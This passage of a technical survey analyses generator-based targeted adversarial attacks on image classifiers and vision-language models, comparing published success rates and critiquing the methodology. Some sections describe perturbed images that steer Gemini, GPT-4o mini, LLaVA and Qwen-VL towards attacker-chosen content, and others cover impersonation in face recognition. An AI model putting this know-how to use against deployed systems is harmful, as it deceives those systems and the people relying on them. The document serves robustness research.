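The auxiliary models account for most of AnyAttack's lead. With CLIP as its only surrogate, it beat the best earlier attack by 1 to 5 points. In a test of whether a model accepts a given description of a picture, AnyAttack scored 44.8% with the auxiliary models and 17.5% without them, while the best earlier attack scored 24.8%. The long training on LAION-400M also helped, since a decoder trained only on the smaller dataset did much worse.

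Zhang and colleagues also tested 100 target pictures on two commercial models. Gemini 1.5 Flash rated the target's caption as at least partially relevant to the altered picture in 31% of cases, and GPT-4o mini in 38%. The best earlier attacks reached 5% on Gemini and 28% on GPT-4o mini. "Partially relevant" is a lenient standard, but the weakest attacks scored between 0% and 2%, so the models seldom gave such ratings by chance.

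An attacker can use a target picture to push a vision-language model towards describing an owl, for example, but can't choose the exact words. *VisInject* (2026), which reuses AnyAttack's published weights without retraining them, notes that AnyAttack can take any picture as its target but can't encode a particular phrase.

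## Which classes can each kind of generator reach?

A generator may accept a thousand classes as targets but reach only some of them. Even for known classes, meaning those it was trained to target, success depends on how many classes share the network. Yang and colleagues trained C-GSP with increasing numbers of target classes and found that its success rate on Inception-v3 and VGG-16 held up for moderate numbers and then fell. They attribute the drop to the limited capacity of a single generator, which has to keep a working pattern for every target in the same weights. They also cite the MAN paper, which uses one network for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and remarks that having so many categories makes it hard to transfer to another model.

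With eight target classes and Inception-v3 as the surrogate, C-GSP averaged a 51.1% success rate on six other networks. When Yang and colleagues used several generators to cover all 1,000 classes, the average on the same six networks fell to 29.1%. The eight classes were a fixed set from earlier work, while the larger test drew its targets at random, so its targets may also have been harder to hit. The Logit attack, which is iterative, averaged only 2.0% in the larger test, though Inception-v3 is a poor surrogate for iterative attacks.

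### Splitting 1,000 classes among several generators

The 29.1% comes from 20 generators, each covering a group of 50 target classes. The attacker uses the generator whose group includes the desired class. Yang and colleagues found that when the classes in a group resembled each other, training converged less well and the attacks transferred less often. They attributed this to interference between the targets. A pattern that raises the score for "hawk" probably raises the score for "owl" too, so a training step for one target partly undoes a step for the other.

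They therefore draw each group with a determinantal point process, a method of random selection that favours sets of dissimilar items:

1. Represent each class c by d_c, its vector of weights in the surrogate's last layer. Similar classes tend to have similar vectors.
2. Compute the similarity of every pair of classes, L_ij = exp(−‖d_i − d_j‖² / 2σ²), where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. It is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones.
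3. Draw a group S of 50 classes with a probability proportional to det(L_S), the determinant of the table of similarities within the group.
4. Repeat until every class belongs to a group.

For a pair of classes with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s². If "owl" and "hawk" have a similarity of 0.9, the determinant is 0.19. If "owl" and "barometer" have a similarity of 0.1, the determinant is 0.99, so the process is about five times as likely to pick the second pair. In practice the algorithm adds one class at a time, and each addition lowers the chance of picking similar classes later.

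But every class must be assigned to a group. If the algorithm removes each group before it draws the next, the last group is the 50 remaining classes, no matter how similar they are. An average over 1,000 classes doesn't show whether results were worse for the later groups.

With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, CGNC's success declined more gradually than C-GSP's as Fang and colleagues added target classes, so five CGNC networks could roughly match 20 C-GSP networks. Using fewer networks saves training and storage but doesn't increase the number of classes that can be targeted.

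*Any Target Can be Offense* rejects training a generator on a far longer list of classes, such as the full ImageNet collection of about 21,000, because of the decline that Yang and colleagues measured. GAKer instead trains on 200 classes and relies on a photograph of the target for all others. Its greedy search looks for dissimilar classes, as C-GSP's partition does, but it leaves 800 ImageNet classes out of training instead of giving every class a generator.

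### 200 known classes and 800 unknown ones

Those 800 classes serve as a test of whether a generator can reach a target it has never trained on. Gonçalves and colleagues adopted the same split for CD-MTA. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16, the average success rates on the unknown classes were:

| Generator | Description of the target | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
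|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-GSP | label | 0.05% | 0.06% | 0.04% | 0.05% |
| CGNC | class name | 2.45% | 2.09% | 0.42% | 0.34% |
| GAKer | photograph, through the surrogate | 41.69% | 23.80% | 5.85% | 1.44% |
| CD-MTA | photograph, through its own encoder | 63.31% | 34.64% | 7.04% | 8.87% |

An attack that made the victim model's predictions random would hit the target class 0.1% of the time, and DenseNet-121 assigned 0.03% of the unaltered pictures to that class. C-GSP therefore failed completely, as expected for a label whose weights were never trained. Poor training in general can't explain the failure, because the same C-GSP network made DenseNet-121 predict the target class in 64.6% of cases when the target was one of the 200 classes it was trained on.

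CGNC did about 20 times better than chance on DenseNet-121. The text embedding evidently gives the generator some information about a new class, but very little of it ends up in the perturbation. CGNC failed almost as often on the surrogate itself, so transfer isn't the main obstacle.

The comparison may somewhat understate CGNC's performance. Gonçalves and colleagues retrained it for the same ten passes as Fang and colleagues, but with 65,000 pictures per pass, about a twentieth of the ImageNet training set that Fang and colleagues used. CGNC's success on known classes had already fallen by about a third when it was trained on a quarter of that set. More training might raise the 2.09%, but matching GAKer would require a more than tenfold increase.

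GAKer and CD-MTA clearly do reach classes that they never practised on. They also reach them much less often than known classes, at least in GAKer's case, where both figures exist:

| GAKer, trained on ResNet-50 | Known classes | Unknown classes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 96.6% | 41.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 82.0% | 23.8% |
| Inception-v3 | 34.3% | 5.9% |
| ViT | 20.8% | 1.4% |

Part of this gap may come from how the target pictures were chosen. For each known class, the test used the training picture with the lowest classification loss, while for an unknown class it drew at random from ten fairly easy pictures. But attacks that target unknown classes also transfer less well. The success rate on DenseNet-121 is 85% of the rate on the surrogate for known classes and 57% for unknown ones, which suggests that GAKer's perturbations for new classes depend more on the particular surrogate.

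An attacker doesn't need a generator that handles unknown classes if the wanted class is among the surrogate's outputs, because an iterative attack can optimise for any of those outputs without prior training. *Any Target Can be Offense* includes one such attack, SU, which runs for 300 steps and rewards perturbations whose cropped parts have similar features to the whole. SU succeeded in 81.2% of cases on GAKer's 200 known classes when transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121. It would probably do about as well on the other 800 classes, where GAKer succeeded in 23.8% of cases, because SU isn't trained on a particular set of classes.

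SU doesn't always do so well. When Fang and colleagues used it to transfer attacks from ResNet-152 to a DenseNet-121, it succeeded in only 16.1% of cases. Still, on ImageNet the main advantage of an image-conditioned generator over a good iterative attack is speed. The generator would offer something a class-score attack cannot if it could reach classes missing from the surrogate's outputs.

### How large is GAKer's gain?

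*Any Target Can be Offense* reports in its abstract that GAKer's success rate on unknown classes is approximately 14.13% higher than that of other generators. This figure is the difference in percentage points between GAKer and C-GSP, the only other generator in that test. GAKer averaged 14.19% over three surrogate models and eight victim models, and C-GSP averaged 0.06%.

Each of those averages counts the surrogate as one of the eight victims. This raises GAKer's average considerably, because its white-box rates of 40% to 43% are far above its rates on the other seven. Without the surrogate, GAKer averages 10.3% and C-GSP averages 0.07%. The gain shrinks to 10.2 points, which is the better figure for an attacker who can't inspect the victim.

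The paper's text also misstates GAKer's success rate on VGG-19 with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. It gives 41.69%, but the paper's table lists 26.02% for VGG-19 and 41.69% for ResNet-50 itself.

A similar slip in *Breaking Dataset Boundaries* favours GAKer. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, the paper lists GAKer's rates on the transformers ViT and DeiT as 2.28% and 10.20%, but these are its rate on CLIP and its overall average. *Any Target Can be Offense* reports 0.51% and 2.55% for those two transformers. CD-MTA reached 5.68% and 12.13%, so its lead on both is larger than its own paper's table shows.

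GAKer's rates look much higher on models that answer questions about pictures. *Any Target Can be Offense* asked two of them, Qwen-VL and LLaVA, whether a picture contained the target, and counted a "yes" as success. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and unknown classes as targets, the results were:

| Pictures | Qwen-VL says the target is present | LLaVA says the target is present |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 8.2% | 7.0% |
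| C-GSP | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| SU | 35.4% | 42.7% |
| GAKer | 52.6% | 56.5% |

A yes-or-no question that names the target is a much easier test than a choice among 1,000 classes, and both models sometimes answered yes for unaltered pictures. They also often still detected the original subject. LLaVA answered no when asked about the original class for only 23.4% of GAKer's pictures, so in at least a third of cases it must have answered yes for both classes. GAKer added evidence for the target without removing the evidence for the original. It still beat SU on both models.

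### Some classes are much easier to reach

GAKer's success rate varies widely among the 800 unknown classes, so an attacker can't count on its 41.7% average on the surrogate, ResNet-50, for any given new class. *Any Target Can be Offense* plots the rate for each class and shows that most exceed 50%, while others are hard to attack. The plot presumably shows results on ResNet-50, because GAKer's averages on other networks are too low for most classes to exceed 50%. If so, the remaining classes must average less than about 33%.

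Success rates also vary among classes the generator saw in training. Over six victim models, CGNC's success rates for its eight target classes, all seen in training, ranged from 46.0% to 75.6% with ResNet-152 as the surrogate and from 38.8% to 64.3% with Inception-v3. Unfamiliarity is therefore not the only thing that makes a class hard, and a test with only eight or ten targets can misrepresent how well a generator does on the rest of ImageNet.

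Adding training classes affects known and unknown targets differently. It makes the task harder for a label-conditioned generator, because every label needs its own pattern. For an image-conditioned generator, each extra class is also another example of how to turn a photograph into a perturbation. *Any Target Can be Offense* measured the effect on GAKer by varying only the number of training classes and always testing on the same 10 known and 500 unknown classes.

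Success on unknown classes rose until 200 training classes, then levelled off, reaching 49.5% on the surrogate with 500. This plateau suggests that adding more classes of the same sort would not close the gap in success between known and unknown classes. The paper names this gap as its main limitation and leaves the explanation to future work.

### Do unknown targets turn into known ones?

A generator that fails on an unknown target might produce a useless pattern, or it might treat a photograph of an owl as one of a hawk because it was trained on hawks. To test for the second kind of failure, Gonçalves and colleagues made 40,000 adversarial examples with each generator, using pictures from only the 800 unknown classes. They then counted how many of the misclassified examples the victims had assigned to the 200 known classes.

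Gonçalves and colleagues repeated the count with random noise in place of a perturbation. About 20% of the errors fell on known classes, as expected if errors fall evenly, since 200 of the 1,000 classes are known. The share was about 30% for CGNC and GAKer, and close to the 20% for random noise for CD-MTA. The researchers conclude that CGNC and GAKer overfit to their training classes, while CD-MTA doesn't.

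The result for CGNC and GAKer is convincing, although the excess is only about 10 percentage points and most of their errors still fell on other classes. The result for CD-MTA is less clear, because successful attacks may count as misclassifications in this test. If so, every success lowers the share of errors that fall on known classes, since the target is always an unknown class.

CD-MTA's success rate on DenseNet-121 is about 35%. If the same share of its misclassified pictures hit their target, and 20% of all its misclassified pictures fall on known classes, then known classes account for 20/65, or 31%, of the misclassified pictures that miss their target. The same calculation gives 31% for CGNC, with a success rate of 2%, and 39% for GAKer, with a success rate of 24%. On these assumptions, CD-MTA's misses would fall on known classes as often as CGNC's do. Counting the classes among the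 misses alone would show whether this is true.

### Birds, aircraft, cars and very small pictures

The 800 unknown classes also come from ImageNet, so Gonçalves and colleagues ran a harder test by attacking classifiers trained on seven other datasets. The generators and surrogates were still trained on ImageNet. For each target class, the attacker supplied one picture from the new dataset or, for CGNC, the class name. The comparison excluded C-GSP because its labels don't apply to a new list of classes.

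Raw success rates can be misleading because the number of classes varies widely among these datasets. A victim with random predictions would predict the target class with a probability of one divided by the number of classes. For a dataset with ten classes, that is 10%, a success rate that would be excellent on ImageNet. The results below use ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and the figures for birds, aircraft and cars are averages over three victims.

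| Dataset | Classes | Chance | CGNC | GAKer | CD-MTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200-2011 (birds) | 200 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 9.4% |
| FGVC Aircraft | 100 | 1.0% | 1.8% | 0.9% | 15.0% |
| Stanford Cars | 196 | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 12.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 4.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | 10.0% | 9.9% | 2.0% | 19.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10.0% | 9.9% | 3.6% | 11.8% |
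| STL-10 | 10 | 10.0% | 10.2% | 3.9% | 6.7% |

CD-MTA scores 15 to 24 times chance on birds, aircraft and cars, about four times chance on CIFAR-100, and about twice chance on SVHN, a dataset of photographed digits. On CIFAR-10 it scores barely above chance with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and slightly below with DenseNet-121. On STL-10 it scores below chance with all three surrogates that Gonçalves and colleagues tried.

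CGNC's rates are almost exactly at chance on six of the seven datasets. It can't turn CLIP's embedding of a car model's name into a perturbation that steers the victim, though the embedding may well contain useful information. GAKer is at or below chance nearly everywhere, so taking a photograph as input is evidently not enough to make a generator work on new kinds of pictures.

A success rate below chance is possible because the target is never the picture's true class. If an attack has no effect, an accurate victim predicts the true class and the success rate is near zero. If the attack changes the victim's predictions without steering them toward the target, the rate is near chance. An attack that doesn't steer the victim can therefore score anywhere between zero and chance, so a rate of 6.7% on STL-10 doesn't by itself show whether CD-MTA steers the victim at all.

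The ablation of CD-MTA's losses provides a better baseline than chance. Trained with the reconstruction loss alone, CD-MTA learns nothing useful about the target but still produces perturbations within the same budget. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, this reconstruction-only version scored 3.0% on CIFAR-10, 4.5% on STL-10 and 6.9% on SVHN, while the complete CD-MTA scored 11.8%, 6.7% and 19.3%. By this measure, CD-MTA steers CIFAR-10 and SVHN classifiers towards the target but has little effect on STL-10. On birds, aircraft and cars, the reconstruction-only version averaged 0.2% or less, so the comparison with chance understates CD-MTA's success there.

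The choice of baseline also affects the paper's headline result, an improvement of up to 17.26 percentage points in attacks on other datasets. That figure matches the gap on SVHN between CD-MTA's 19.26% and GAKer's 2.00%. CGNC scored 9.87% on the same dataset, apparently without steering the victim at all, so about half of the 17 points is just the gap between GAKer's score and chance. The results on aircraft and cars are more impressive, despite lower success rates.

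Gonçalves and colleagues credit CD-MTA's use of spatial detail for its success on birds, aircraft and cars, where classes differ in small features. The similarity between source and target may also have helped, because each of those datasets shows only one general kind of object. Turning one car into another is a smaller change than turning a ship into a frog, which an attacker may have to do in CIFAR-10. Gao, Cheng and colleagues had found that a feature-space attack reached the class ranked second for the clean picture far more often than the class ranked last.

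CD-MTA did better on aircraft than on birds, even though ImageNet includes dozens of bird species and only a few kinds of aircraft, so familiar subject matter doesn't explain the results very well. Training with three surrogates at once added about 5 points on these three datasets, half as much as it added on unknown ImageNet classes.

The attacker still needs a picture of the target. Gonçalves and colleagues consider this realistic because, in face recognition for example, someone who wants to impersonate a particular user knows who that user is and can find a photograph. The photograph doesn't have to come from the system's training data. However, the researchers didn't test CD-MTA on faces.

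Yang and colleagues tested C-GSP on faces, with five people as targets. Trained with ArcFace as the surrogate, it fooled four other face recognition systems in 47.9% to 67.8% of cases. The rates aren't comparable with those for classifiers, because these systems accept two faces as the same person if their similarity exceeds a threshold. C-GSP also had to train on its targets and would need more training for each new one. An image-conditioned generator would avoid that extra training if CD-MTA's results carried over to faces.

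### Unknown to the generator, known to the surrogate

The surrogate may already recognise a class that the generator never trained on. In the ImageNet test, the generators trained on 200 target classes, but the surrogate and the victims had learned all 1,000 from the same training pictures. The test therefore shows what a generator can do with a new target when the attacker already has a classifier that recognises it. An attacker without the victim's training data wouldn't have such a classifier.

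Gonçalves and colleagues call this data leakage and find it in several attacks that claim to work across domains. The disagreement is partly about what "domain" means. For instance, Fang and colleagues trained CGNC on comic-book pictures, attacked ImageNet classifiers, and described this as a case where the attacker knows nothing about the victim's training data. The pictures came from elsewhere, but the surrogate had been trained on ImageNet, so its gradients gave the generator detailed information about ImageNet's classes.

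*Towards Transferable Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2023) also aims to attack without data from the victim's domain, and calls the usual assumption that attackers have such data unrealistic. But Gonçalves and colleagues list it among the attacks with leakage, because its surrogate was trained on the dataset that was supposed to be unknown. Their criticism is fair if "unknown" is meant to cover everything the attacker uses. It doesn't invalidate the earlier results, which show that a generator can learn from one set of images and work on another.

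They also argue that GAKer's success on the unknown ImageNet classes comes largely from what the surrogate has learned about those classes, because GAKer passes each target photograph through the surrogate during the attack.

The results on other datasets support them. In transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, GAKer reached unknown ImageNet classes 240 times as often as chance. It reached bird classes only about twice as often as chance, and aircraft and car classes less often than chance. The drop should have been smaller if the extractor described any object equally well. The choice of layer could also be responsible, because GAKer takes its features from the end of the network, where details that don't help separate ImageNet's classes may be lost. But this is close to the same objection, since the extractor's training classes determine which details it keeps.

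The objection applies in a weaker form to CD-MTA's own ImageNet test. Gonçalves and colleagues write that CD-MTA doesn't rely on any pretrained information about the target class, but the surrogate in its training loss was also trained on the unknown classes. If the surrogate learned a feature for an owl's flat, round face to tell owls from hawks, CD-MTA can learn to trigger that feature while training on photos of cats, and then use it when the attacker supplies a photo of an owl.

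It is unclear how much the surrogate's training on the target classes helps CD-MTA, which matches features from a middle layer. These are probably less class-specific than features at the end of the network. Training the surrogate on only the 200 known classes and attacking a victim trained on all 1,000 would measure the effect. Without that test, the 34.64% on DenseNet-121 is a result for classes the surrogate was trained on. The results on birds, aircraft and cars are closer to a real test of unknown classes, because the attack used no classifier trained on those labels.

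The choice of known classes may also make the ImageNet test easier. The greedy search picks 200 classes that differ from one another, so many of the remaining 800 probably closely resemble one of those 200. For example, ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds, and a generator trained on a few of them has already learned much about the others. Holding out a whole family of classes, such as all dogs or all birds, would test whether a generator can reach targets unlike any it was trained on.

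An attacker whose surrogate lacks the wanted class can also use closely related classes. In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have ...*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021) attacked victim models whose classes and training data could be entirely different from the surrogate's. They first built a table matching the surrogate's classes to the victim's. To target a given victim class, they then steered the image towards the surrogate classes most closely related to it. They found that these targeted attacks can succeed on entirely new label sets and provide a good starting point for attacks that query the victim.

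A generator that can't take a new class as its target might still reach that class through a proxy, a similar class it was trained to target. If a victim has a class for one species of owl, for example, a C-GSP network trained to target "owl" might reach it unchanged. The attacker would have to know which of the victim's classes correspond to which labels, and two species of owl would share the same proxy. A target photograph can in principle separate the two species, and CD-MTA's 9.4% on the 200 bird species suggests that it sometimes does.

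## Does conditioning on target features make attacks transfer better?

GAKer and CD-MTA use a photograph of the target, which lets them target classes that can't be specified with a label. Published comparisons contain little evidence that the photograph also helps with known classes, although it could give the generator more information about what the target looks like. For known classes, changing the generator has produced larger gains than changing how the target is given to it.

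### GAKer against label-conditioned generators

*Any Target Can be Offense* compares GAKer, ESMA and C-GSP, each trained on the same 200 ImageNet classes. The eight victim models are five convolutional networks, the vision transformers ViT and DeiT, and CLIP. One of the eight is always the surrogate, which raises the average because most attacks succeed on their own surrogate more than 90% of the time. Each cell in the table gives the published average first, then the average without the surrogate.

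| Surrogate | C-GSP | ESMA | GAKer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 42.0% / 35.6% | 61.4% / 56.5% | 58.7% / 53.3% |
| VGG-19 | 24.7% / 15.4% | 26.2% / 16.3% | 26.2% / 16.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 37.4% / 29.8% | 31.7% / 24.5% | 50.7% / 44.9% |

ESMA receives only a class label, yet it did slightly better than GAKer with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and about equally well with VGG-19. GAKer clearly beat ESMA only with DenseNet-121, where ESMA's training seems to have gone badly. ESMA hit the target on DenseNet-121 itself in only 81.5% of cases, compared with over 95% on each of the other surrogates, and it fell behind C-GSP, which it had beaten with ResNet-50 and VGG-19. GAKer's average lead over ESMA across the three surrogates, 5.5 points, comes entirely from DenseNet-121.

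GAKer beat C-GSP with every surrogate model, and by 17 points on the published average with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. But ESMA beat C-GSP by 19 points with the same surrogate, without taking a photograph of the target as input. GAKer and ESMA both use a U-Net, and both train by comparing the altered picture with real pictures of the target. Either the U-Net or this training method could explain why they did better than C-GSP.

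The test also used only one photograph for each known class, so GAKer received only 200 different target vectors. If the same generator looked up these vectors by class label, it would produce exactly the same perturbations. Any benefit on known classes must therefore come from training, which used 325 photographs of each class. This variety might help GAKer learn more general features of the class, or it might waste capacity on differences between photographs that don't matter to any victim model.

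TTP, which has no target input at all, also did well. Because it needs a separate network for each class, the comparison used ten of the 200 classes. Without the surrogate, the averages were:

| Surrogate | TTP | GAKer |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 52.9% | 60.7% |
| VGG-19 | 28.2% | 15.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 60.1% | 54.6% |

TTP had an advantage because it used a separate network for each class, while GAKer used one network for 200 classes. Still, TTP transferred better than GAKer from two of the three surrogates, so a generator can transfer well without taking a photograph of the target as input, although TTP does use such photographs in its loss.

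The abstract of *Any Target Can be Offense* reports a gain of about 4.23% for GAKer on known classes, which matches none of these comparisons. It is close to the average of GAKer's 10.5-point lead over C-GSP, its 5.5-point lead over ESMA and its 3.3-point deficit against TTP. If it is that average, it combines tests on different sets of classes and obscures GAKer's worse result against TTP.

### From convolutional networks to vision transformers

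All of these attacks become weaker when the surrogate is a convolutional network and the victim is a vision transformer. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the success rates on known classes were:

| Attack | Four convolutional victims, average | ViT | DeiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SU (iterative) | 63.7% | 8.2% | 21.8% |
| C-GSP | 49.1% | 16.4% | 29.4% |
| ESMA | 72.0% | 28.0% | 55.5% |
| GAKer | 70.4% | 20.8% | 50.3% |

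GAKer loses more than ESMA but less than C-GSP when the victims are transformers instead of convolutional networks. Its average on ViT and DeiT is about 51% of its average on the convolutional victims, compared with 58% for ESMA and 47% for C-GSP. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, GAKer was the weakest of the three on both transformers. If a photograph gave the generator a description of the target that was less tied to the surrogate, GAKer should have lost less than both of the others. One possible reason it didn't is that GAKer describes the photograph with the surrogate's own features.

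SU's success rate drops much more, to only about 24% of what it was. SU beat C-GSP by 15 points on convolutional victims but did worse than C-GSP on both transformers. Training a generator on many pictures seems to help with unfamiliar architectures, however the generator receives its target.

Factors other than the difference between convolutional networks and transformers also limit transfer. GAKer succeeded more often on DeiT, a transformer, than on Inception-v3, a convolutional network, where its success rate was 34.3%. It also succeeded more than twice as often on DeiT as on ViT, although the two models have nearly the same structure and differ mainly in their training.

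CGNC shows a similar pattern. Fang and colleagues used ResNet-152 as the surrogate model and tested the attack on six transformer-based networks, where CGNC's success rate averaged 49.8% and C-GSP's averaged 30.8%. CGNC's rate was between 48% and 60% on five of the networks but only 19.5% on ViT, so an average over transformers depends heavily on which ones are included.

### The eight-class protocol

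Researchers have compared most class-conditioned generators on a small set of target classes. Yang and colleagues used eight classes and 1,000 images from the 2017 contest on adversarial attacks. Each generator altered every image once per class, giving 8,000 attacks on each victim model. The perturbation budget was 16, the surrogate was Inception-v3 or ResNet-152, and the main results covered six other convolutional networks.

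Later papers kept this protocol, so their results are easier to compare. The averages below use the C-GSP paper's own figures, as Chen and colleagues do in their comparison with Dual-Flow.

| Generator | Description of the target | On Inception-v3 itself | From Inception-v3 to six victims | From ResNet-152 to six victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-GSP | one-hot label | 93.4% | 51.1% | 47.0% |
| CGNC | text embedding | 96.0% | 52.8% | 58.4% |
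| 2D-TGAF | latent of a generated picture | 98.2% | 68.9% | 64.3% |
| Dual-Flow | text embedding | 90.1% | 74.0% | 70.8% |

None of these four generators takes a photograph of the target, and all minimise the cross-entropy of the target class. Dual-Flow has the highest averages, leading CGNC by 21 points when attacks transfer from Inception-v3 and by 12 when they transfer from ResNet-152. Both use the same kind of text description, so the lead must come from Dual-Flow's diffusion model and how Chen and colleagues train it.

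The gains from better descriptions are smaller. In ablations, replacing labels with text in CGNC added 2 to 11 points on average, and replacing text with latents in 2D-TGAF added 4 to 6 points.

Information about the target's appearance may still help Dual-Flow, but Stable Diffusion's weights already contain it, so the attacker doesn't have to supply a photograph of the target.

Success on the surrogate is a poor predictor of transfer. Dual-Flow did worst of the four on the surrogate, Inception-v3, but best on the other networks. This is another reason to exclude the surrogate when comparing averages, as the eight-class papers do for their main results.

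The size of a lead in points also depends on the perturbation budget. In transfer tests from ResNet-152 to VGG-16, CGNC led C-GSP by 17 points with a budget of 16 and by 6 with a budget of 8, although it was about 1.4 times as successful as C-GSP at both budgets.

### Two sets of results for C-GSP

The table above puts CGNC less than 2 points ahead of C-GSP from Inception-v3. Fang and colleagues report a gain of about 10 points in the same test. The difference comes from two victims, for which they list much lower results for C-GSP than Yang and colleagues do:

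| Victim | C-GSP, from Yang and colleagues | C-GSP, from Fang and colleagues | CGNC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | 66.9% | 46.6% | 59.4% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 66.6% | 36.7% | 48.1% |
| Other four victims, average | 43.3% | 43.3% | 52.3% |
| All six, average | 51.1% | 42.7% | 52.8% |

With C-GSP's original figures, it beats CGNC on both of these victims. The choice of figures matters less for attacks from ResNet-152, where CGNC leads by an average of 17.9 points with the lower C-GSP figures and 11.4 points with the original ones.

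Fang and colleagues also tested both generators on all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set. With Inception-v3 as the source model, C-GSP averaged 44.3% and CGNC 54.1%, again a gain of about 10 points. C-GSP reached 45.3% on Inception-v4 and 36.0% on Inception-ResNet-v2, close to the lower figures in the table. The lower figures are therefore unlikely to be copying errors. They probably come from a new test of C-GSP, placed in the same row as older results for the other victim models.

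The reason C-GSP did worse in the new test is less clear. The generator may have been weaker, because it reached the target on Inception-v3 in 84.3% of cases, compared with 93.4% in the original paper. The larger set of images probably didn't cause the drop, since CGNC's rate on Inception-v3 hardly changed between the two sets.

The victim models may also have differed. Yang and colleagues found that C-GSP and CD-AP each did about equally well on Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2, but Fang and colleagues found that C-GSP and CGNC each did roughly 10 points worse on Inception-ResNet-v2 than on Inception-v4. This could be because the two groups used different copies of Inception-ResNet-v2 or prepared its input differently. If so, Yang and colleagues tested on a network that was easier to fool, and comparing their figures with CGNC's is unfair to CGNC.

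Yang and colleagues tested C-GSP on DenseNet-201, but the later papers list the same numbers under DenseNet-121. In the larger test, Fang and colleagues measured 57.3% for C-GSP on DenseNet-121, so the older figure of 46.4% in their main comparison makes C-GSP look too weak on this model.

The test on 50,000 pictures is the best available comparison because one team ran both generators against the same victim models. It supports a gain of about 10 points for attacks transferred from Inception-v3 and 20 for those from ResNet-152, but these estimates may be too high if that copy of C-GSP was poorly trained. The advantage of 2D-TGAF and Dual-Flow over C-GSP is more certain because their attacks from Inception-v3 beat even C-GSP's original average, by 18 and 23 points respectively.

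Liu and colleagues also use the original figures, which produces an odd result. With Inception-v3 as the source model, 2D-TGAF beats C-GSP by 20 points or more on four victims but loses to it by 3 points on Inception-ResNet-v2. It is more likely that the two methods were tested on different versions of Inception-ResNet-v2 than that C-GSP is unusually strong against that network.

### Separating the condition from the loss

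GAKer uses the target's features both as an input and in its loss, so we can't tell from its results which use matters for transfer. We can group the other generators by what they take as input and what their loss uses. TTP and CD-AP are in the row for classes because each of their networks has one fixed target class.

| What specifies the target | Loss based on the target's class score | Loss based on likeness to real target pictures |
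|---|---|---|
| A class, given as a label, text or generated picture, or fixed for the whole network | CD-AP, MAN, CAG, GAP++, C-GSP, CGNC, 2D-TGAF, Dual-Flow | TTP, ESMA |
| A picture supplied by the attacker | none | GAKer, CD-MTA, AnyAttack |

The right-hand column includes losses that compare outputs, as TTP's usually does, and losses that compare earlier features, as GAKer's and CD-MTA's do.

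The best evidence about the loss is the comparison of TTP with CD-AP. TTP did better in its own paper, but the eight-class results are mixed. With ResNet-152 as the source model, TTP averaged 60.1% in tests by Fang and colleagues, and CD-AP averaged 40.7% in tests by Yang and colleagues.

With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, published results for TTP disagree. Yang and colleagues measured an average of 46.0%, about 1 point above CD-AP's 45.1%, while Fang and colleagues measured 31.1%, 14 points below CD-AP. A loss based on real target pictures can help a great deal, but its advantage depends on the surrogate and on training details that the papers don't fully explain.

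The evidence about the input is weaker. The ablations of CGNC and 2D-TGAF held the loss fixed, but they replaced one description of a class with another. No test in these papers replaces a class with a photograph while keeping everything else the same.

ESMA and GAKer come closest to a controlled comparison, but their losses differ. GAKer uses cosine distance and adds a term for the perturbation alone, while ESMA compares outputs and aims at easy samples. Their results from ResNet-50 and VGG-19 are roughly equal, which suggests that conditioning on a target photograph adds little on known classes. But the photograph could also be helping GAKer while its loss hurts it by a similar amount.

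Another gap is the table's empty cell, which is for a generator that takes a photograph as input but trains only on the target's class score. Testing one would show whether the photograph helps without the feature loss. AIM, which takes a picture of the target, might belong there, but Wang and colleagues describe only its input, not its loss.

Four versions of GAKer would be enough to separate the effect of the conditioning input from the effect of the loss. Two would receive the target picture's features, and two a learned vector for its class. In each pair, one would train with GAKer's cosine loss and the other with cross-entropy. All four would use the same U-Net, source pictures, target pictures and known classes. At GAKer's reported training time of 132 hours, training all four would take about 22 days on one graphics card for each surrogate.

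The version with a class vector and the cosine loss might even transfer best because, like TTP, it would have to match what all the photographs of a class have in common. The version with the photograph could lower its loss further by copying details of that picture, such as an unusual pose, which are of little use against another network.

### The 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues tested three targeted generators under the same conditions, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate: TTP and AIM, both discussed above, and M3D. M3D trains its generator against two classifiers at once and penalises perturbations on which they disagree, so that the generator relies less on the quirks of either. Like CD-AP, it targets a class and uses class scores in its loss.

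| Generator | On ResNet-50 itself | Three convolutional victims | Four transformer-based victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTP | 71.1% | 52.3% | 24.7% |
| M3D | 88.5% | 76.0% | 51.3% |
| AIM | 69.4% | 36.9% | 22.5% |

M3D had the best results by a wide margin without using any picture of the target. AIM, the only one of the three that takes a target picture as input, did worst on average. It beat TTP on ViT, 12.2% to 8.0%, and tied with it on PiT, another transformer. The picture might help against very different architectures, but two results from generators that differ in many ways are not enough to establish this.

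The benchmark doesn't include C-GSP, CGNC, GAKer or Dual-Flow, so it can't settle whether conditioning on labels or on target features makes attacks transfer better. Among the targeted attacks it does include, L2T has the highest average. L2T is an iterative method that transforms the input image before each step and doesn't use a target image.

Wang and colleagues claim more than their results support. They write that attacks on intermediate features consistently transfer better than attacks on class scores, because networks share more of their intermediate features. Clean feature mixup did have the highest average among the iterative attacks with special objectives, at 37.7%. But FFT, which strengthens target-class features in a middle layer, averaged 13.3%, less than the Logit attack's 14.8%. Clean feature mixup blends in features from unrelated pictures, so its success is not evidence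 that features describe a target better than a class does.

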